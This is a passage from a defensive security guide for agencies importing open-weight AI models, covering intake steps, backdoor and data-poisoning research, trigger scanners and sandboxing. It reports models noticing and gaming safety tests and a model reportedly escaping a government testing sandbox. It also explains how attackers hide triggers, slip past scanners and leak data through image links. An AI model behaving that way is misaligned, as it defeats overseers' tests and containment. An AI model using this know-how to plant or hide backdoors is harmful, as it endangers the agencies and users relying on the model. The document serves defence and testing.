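An agency that picked ten models at random from this platform would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one false alarm and a 0.2% chance of having picked a malicious model. The chance of a malicious model should be even lower if the agency picks from known publishers. Any alarm is then very probably false, but the agency will see so few that it can investigate each one properly or choose another model. Protect AI's strict approach therefore suits an importing agency better than it suits Hugging Face.

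A clean scan gives less assurance than it seems to. In the example, it lowers the chance that a model is malicious from one in 5,000 to about one in 100,000, a large reduction in an already small risk. But the 95% detection rate applies to the average malicious upload. Someone who wants to get into a government network can test a file against the public scanners and upload it only when none of them flags it. Such an attacker would probably also impersonate a known publisher, as the fake OpenAI release did, so "known publisher" has to mean an account that the agency has confirmed through the developer's own website.

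### An intake procedure

The guidance supports six steps, though none of the documents presents them as a single sequence. Staff should complete all six before anyone loads the model outside quarantine.

1. **Download into quarantine.** NSA and its partners warn, "Do not run models right away in the enterprise environment", and advise inspecting them in a secure zone first. Staff should use a tool that only copies files, because some common libraries download and load a model in one command. They should also request an exact version. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, found that outsiders can re-register abandoned account names and put a different model at the old address. Quarantine keeps malware away from the agency's other systems, provided the machine holds no real passwords or keys. A software container alone is not enough isolation, since one version of the fake Qwen2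 malware could break out of its container and take over the server. Signs of trouble include attempts to connect to the outside and heavy processor use when nobody is running anything. A quiet machine proves little, because malware can wait.

2. **Verify the hash and any signature.** This catches a damaged download, or a file that someone replaced after the publisher computed the hash. Failure shows as a mismatch, and staff should then delete the files and contact the publisher. The hash should come from somewhere other than the download platform if possible, since an intruder there could replace both. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its production infrastructure, as Underhill (2026), in *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, reported.

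3. **Prefer safetensors.** This stops code in the weights file from running on loading. A file that the safetensors loader rejects has failed, and so has a folder whose weights come only as pickle, often with names ending in .bin, .pt or .pth. The agency can look for the developer's own safetensors version or choose another model. If it has to have this one, staff can convert the file themselves on the quarantined machine, using a current version of PyTorch with weight-only loading left on.

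4. **Refuse bundled code.** This would have stopped both the fake Qwen2 models and the fake OpenAI release. The usual sign is an error message saying that the model needs `trust_remote_code`, or instructions on the model's page to run a script. If the agency cannot do without the model, a programmer should read every line of the code and keep a reviewed copy, so that the publisher cannot change it later. Somebody should read the chat template as well, which is usually short.

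5. **Scan everything.** NSA and its partners recommend scanners that the organisation has approved, "if and when available". Scanning catches known malware and obvious misuse of risky functions, including in files that staff thought were harmless. An alarm is easy to see, but a miss looks exactly like a clean result. The lack of a warning may not even mean that a scan took place. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page says that a file with no badge may still be waiting, or the scan may have failed.

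6. **Record the approved version in a registry.** The entry should include the hash of every file, the source, the date and the results of the checks. This prevents anyone from replacing an approved model with a later version that nobody has examined. Two of Düzgün's five models became more dangerous in just this way. Their publisher uploaded them on 22 and 24 November, and on the 26th rewrote the templates to make the model print the command. Failure shows as a file on a working server whose hash is not in the registry. The registry is also useful when somebody discovers a malicious model after the agency has imported it. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five models by 29 November, but that one was still available from Ollama, another platform. The German site identified the copy by its hash, without downloading it.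 An agency with a complete registry could search its own servers the same way.

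## Testing for hidden behaviour and limiting the damage

The agency's chosen model could contain a backdoor even if staff downloaded it from the developer's own account, the signature is valid, the weights are in safetensors format and scanners found nothing. Someone could have planted the backdoor before the developer signed the weights. File scanners will not find it because it is a pattern in billions of ordinary numbers, not code.

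A backdoor in the agency's summariser might make the model leave out any criticism of a certain contractor. Summaries of documents that don't mention the contractor would be unaffected, and the altered ones would look fine to anyone who had not read the original.

### How few documents can plant a backdoor

The 2024 Anthropic paper *Sleeper Agents* showed that a backdoor can survive standard safety training. The researchers had full control of the training and planted the backdoors themselves. An outsider who can only slip documents into the training data has a harder job. Researchers used to assume that this job got even harder as models grew, because the attacker would need to control a fixed share of a larger dataset.

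*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, so a model that learned the pattern would write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input.

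The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data. If the attack had required 0.1%, a share used in earlier research, the attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

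Writing gibberish is harmless and easy to notice. The team got similar results with two other behaviours: switching from English to German, and complying with harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse. Neither is as subtle as leaving out a criticism. The leading open-weight models are also far larger than 13 billion parameters, and the researchers controlled how many poisoned documents reached the model, while a real attacker has to get them past the developer's filters. Still, 250 web pages is so few that an agency cannot assume a large training set made them ineffective.

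### Searching the weights for a trigger

An agency with the weights on its own machines can look inside the model for signs of a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that does this without knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance. It relies on backdoored models having memorised some of the examples that created the backdoor. The scanner works in three steps:

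1. It prompts the model with the special markers that normally structure a chat, which can make the model repeat fragments of its training data, including the trigger.
2. It picks out suspicious strings from those fragments.
3. It feeds the strings back to the model and ranks them by how strongly the model reacts. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and to make its answer unusually predictable.

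Microsoft's researchers tested the scanner on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters in which they had planted backdoors. In their technical paper, Bullwinkel and colleagues report that it found the backdoor in 36 of 41 models trained to give one fixed response, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. False alarms matter less to an agency than they would to Hugging Face, because agency staff can test a suspected trigger by typing it into the model. The scanner cannot repair a model, and the main option is to discard it, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*.

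The scanner is weaker against backdoors whose responses vary. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models trained to write insecure code when triggered. A backdoor that leaves criticism out of summaries would probably be even harder to detect, since the summary would be different for every document.

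*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) questions whether backdoored models reliably leak their triggers. The researchers built a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one had anything to do with the backdoor, and even that one would not have triggered it. The experiment tested only the scanner's premise, but the result suggests that a trigger without fixed wording is much harder to extract.

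The evidence also conflicts on how exact a trigger has to be. Microsoft found that part of a trigger often works, which makes triggers easier to search for. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than the planted trigger set off the hidden behaviour. But in Souly and colleagues' language-switching models, phrases that only resembled the trigger mostly had no effect. An attacker who knows how the scanner works could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

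Another approach is to watch the model's internal activity while it works. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes simple detectors for telling when a backdoored model is about to misbehave. Given a random triggered prompt and a random ordinary one, they ranked the triggered prompt higher more than 99% of the time. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria in Paris separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models of one and eight billion parameters. These researchers already knew about the backdoors, and nobody had trained the models to evade the detectors.

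An agency with the necessary expertise should run a scanner of this kind. If the scanner finds a working trigger, the agency can reject the model. If it finds nothing, the model is less likely to contain a crude backdoor, in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed response, but this is little evidence against subtler ones.

### What tests of Chinese models have found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has tested several Chinese open-weight models. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers, much as an importing agency would. It tested resistance to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. Attacks that CAISI tailored to the model were more successful, though GLM-5.2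 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as closed American ones. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests for help with hacking, but never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working exploit.

In September 2025, CAISI found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those running on leading American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated Chinese government narratives more often. CAISI later found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese.

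In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike published tests that came closer to finding something that looks like a backdoor. Its researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 for code and added irrelevant political details to some prompts. R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time without such details, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. The researchers ran the downloaded weights, so a filter in DeepSeek's app cannot explain the difference.

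These findings are easy to run together, but they support three different claims to very different degrees:

- **Weak security**, meaning that outsiders can easily manipulate the model, has strong support for the DeepSeek models of 2025. GLM-5.2 did considerably better, so it is not a fixed property of Chinese models.
- **Political bias** also has strong support. It matters a lot if the agency summarises Chinese-language news and much less if it summarises maintenance reports.
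- **Deliberate sabotage**, meaning that someone trained the model to harm its users, has no good public evidence behind it. CrowdStrike itself thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code, and suggested that the effect was an accidental result of training the model to follow the party line.

The lack of evidence for sabotage is only mildly reassuring. CAISI measured GLM-5.2's capabilities, its resistance to hijacking and its safeguards, but did not search for planted triggers. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined how well a newer Moonshot model can hack. The chairmen who warned of hidden differences in the House Homeland Security Committee's report have not publicly shown that one exists, though the report has a classified annex.

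Models may also behave differently because they notice they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within months Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models. For example, the reasoning of DeepSeek's V4 Pro included a remark that a scenario was probably fictional. Noticing tests makes good behaviour in them weaker evidence of how a model will behave in real use, although it isn't a backdoor.

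### How many prompts a test would need

Without a scanner, the agency can only find a backdoor by setting it off by chance. If the trigger occurs in a fraction *p* of test prompts, the chance that none of *n* prompts contains it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A 95% chance of including the trigger at least once therefore takes about 3/*p* prompts.

| Share of test prompts containing the trigger | Prompts needed | Time at ten prompts a second |
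|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 8 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 3.5 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 9.5 years |

An agency can afford to run three million prompts, but that number is enough only if the tester recognises the bad behaviour whenever it appears. Gibberish is easy to recognise. If the bad behaviour is leaving out a criticism, and an automated grader catches only one omission in ten, the agency needs 30 million prompts for the same assurance.

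A bigger problem is that nobody knows *p*, and an attacker can make it practically zero by using a long random string as the trigger. Such a string would also never appear in the agency's normal work, so the backdoor would stay harmless until the attacker sent in a document containing it, which is easy if the agency accepts documents from the public. Even millions of clean test results don't measure this risk, because the attacker chooses when the trigger appears.

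Testers are more likely to find hidden behaviour if the test resembles real use. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents with backdoors triggered by the user's city, a range of network addresses, or the language or formality of the request. A model with an address trigger would behave normally in a quarantine environment that used other addresses. Staff should therefore test with the same standing instructions, document types and languages that the working system will use, and with realistic locations and addresses. They should also leave such details out of the working system's prompts unless the model needs them.

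### How far the recommended tests help

The agencies recommend several kinds of testing, most of which are better at finding ordinary faults than backdoors. NSA and its partners advise adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model fail, and suggest hiring outside experts to do it. This is a good way to find weak security of the kind CAISI measured in DeepSeek, but it will find a backdoor only if a tester happens to use the trigger.

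The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends performance tests before use and periodically afterwards, because deviations from expected results can indicate poisoning. This works for poisoning that makes a model worse in general, but a successful backdoor produces no deviation unless a test contains the trigger. Performance tests also catch mistakes in setting the model up. CAISI reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check for such mistakes before relying on its own results, and an agency can easily do the same.

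Monitoring inputs and outputs continues after the model goes into use, when the attacker might send the trigger. The Australian centre says that unusual outputs could indicate a backdoor. Monitoring would detect gibberish or a sudden command, but a summary with one paragraph missing looks normal. To detect the omission, the agency has to have staff check a sample of summaries against the original documents, or give the same documents to a second model and compare the results. The centre recommends comparing several models, although it warns that this takes extra resources. The second model should come from an unrelated developer, since two models trained on the same poisoned data, or one trained on the other's outputs, could share the fault.

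The Australian centre also suggests altering the model before use by fine-tuning it, compressing it or pruning it (removing some of its weights). Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor, at a speed that depended on how they had planted it. *Sleeper Agents* showed that a backdoor can also survive further training. An agency that does not know the trigger cannot tell whether the backdoor has weakened or survived. Altering the weights may still be worthwhile if the agency was going to fine-tune the model anyway, but the altered model needs a new hash and new tests.

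The 2025 guidance from NSA and its partners offers the rule of thumb that gradual change during use probably means data drift, while abrupt and dramatic change probably means that someone is trying to compromise the model. This is reasonable for attacks on a running system, but it fails for a backdoor that was there on the first day, because there is no earlier, clean period to compare with. If the trigger occurs in one document in 10,000 and ruins the summary each time, average accuracy is a hundredth of a percentage point lower from the start, which no monitoring chart would show.

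Abrupt changes can also be innocent. One of the agencies' own examples of drift is a data source that switches from miles to kilometres, which would happen overnight. A better method for an agency with frozen weights is to run a fixed set of documents through the model every week, with the randomness turned off, and compare the answers with the first week's. If the answers change noticeably, somebody has changed the weights, the software or the settings. If they stay the same while the quality of daily work falls, the incoming documents have probably changed.

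### Limiting what a bad model can do

Testing cannot rule out a backdoor, so the agency should also limit the harm a backdoored model could do. This doesn't require knowing what triggers the backdoor. NSA and its partners recommend running models in a sandbox (a hardened container or virtual machine cut off from other systems) behind a firewall with an allow list, which blocks every connection except those the agency has approved. The Australian centre also recommends least privilege for software, which means giving each program only the permissions its task requires.

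A sandbox has to be set up correctly. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reports that, according to the American firm Frontier Security, Kimi K3 got out of a British government cyber-testing sandbox. It also reports that models from American companies had been involved in similar breaches. Ticong (2026), in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, describes a dispute over whether the sandbox's configuration was to blame. Either way, an agency should test its own sandbox by trying to get out of it, rather than rely on the model to stay inside.

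NSA and its partners also recommend logging inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors. Once someone discovers a trigger, staff can search the logs for every document that contained it and redo those summaries, though logging does not prevent the first bad summary. The logs will hold copies of sensitive documents, so they need the same protection as the originals.

Rollback, or returning quickly to the last version known to be good, is useful after a faulty update, but it does not help if the backdoor was in the first version the agency approved. The agency then needs to be able to switch to an approved model from a different developer. The security agencies rightly advise a full evaluation before deploying any new version. The developer may have trained the new weights on different data, so approval of the old version is worth little for the new one.

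### Running the weights or buying a service

An agency could avoid much of this work by using a vendor's hosted model. The choice mostly shifts the risks around.

| | Weights on the agency's own servers | Vendor's service |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Can stay in-house | Goes to the vendor |
| Version | Changes only when the agency changes it | May change without the agency's approval, unless the contract forbids it |
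| Search for backdoors | Possible, because staff have the weights | Only the vendor can do it |
| Testing, patching and monitoring | The agency's job | Largely the vendor's job, hard for the agency to check |
| Filters around the model | The agency has to add them | Often included |

Freezing the version keeps test results valid but leaves the model's weaknesses in place. If researchers publish a new way of hijacking the model, the agency's copy stays vulnerable unless staff import a newer one or add a filter. The software that runs the model needs security updates even if the model doesn't change. A small agency without staff to do this work may be safer with a vendor, provided that it can send its data off-site and the contract covers security.

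CAISI warns that tests of a developer's hosted service may give different results from its own tests of the model's weights, particularly for security and safeguards. An agency should therefore test the exact version it will run, with any compression applied.

A model's permissions matter even more than where it runs. A summariser on an isolated server that can only receive a document and return text cannot send anything out or change a record, so the worst a backdoor can do is mislead the reader. The exception is when staff read the summaries in a web browser with internet access. The model could then write an image link with confidential text in its address, and the browser would send that text to an attacker when it tried to load the image. Showing summaries as plain text prevents this. Staff should still read the original document before making important decisions.

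A backdoor is much more dangerous in an agent that reads email, searches files and updates databases, because a trigger can lead directly to an action. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes backdoored agents that leak data through the tools they are allowed to use. An allow list offers limited protection, since an agent with permission to send email can leak a file by email. Agents without a backdoor can also be hijacked, and CAISI warns that hijacked agents can steal data or download and run malicious code.

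The agency should therefore give an agent separate, narrow permissions for each task, such as reading one folder or drafting a message without sending it. A person should approve anything that is hard to undo, including payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The approval screen should show the exact action the software will carry out, because a backdoored model could describe it falsely.
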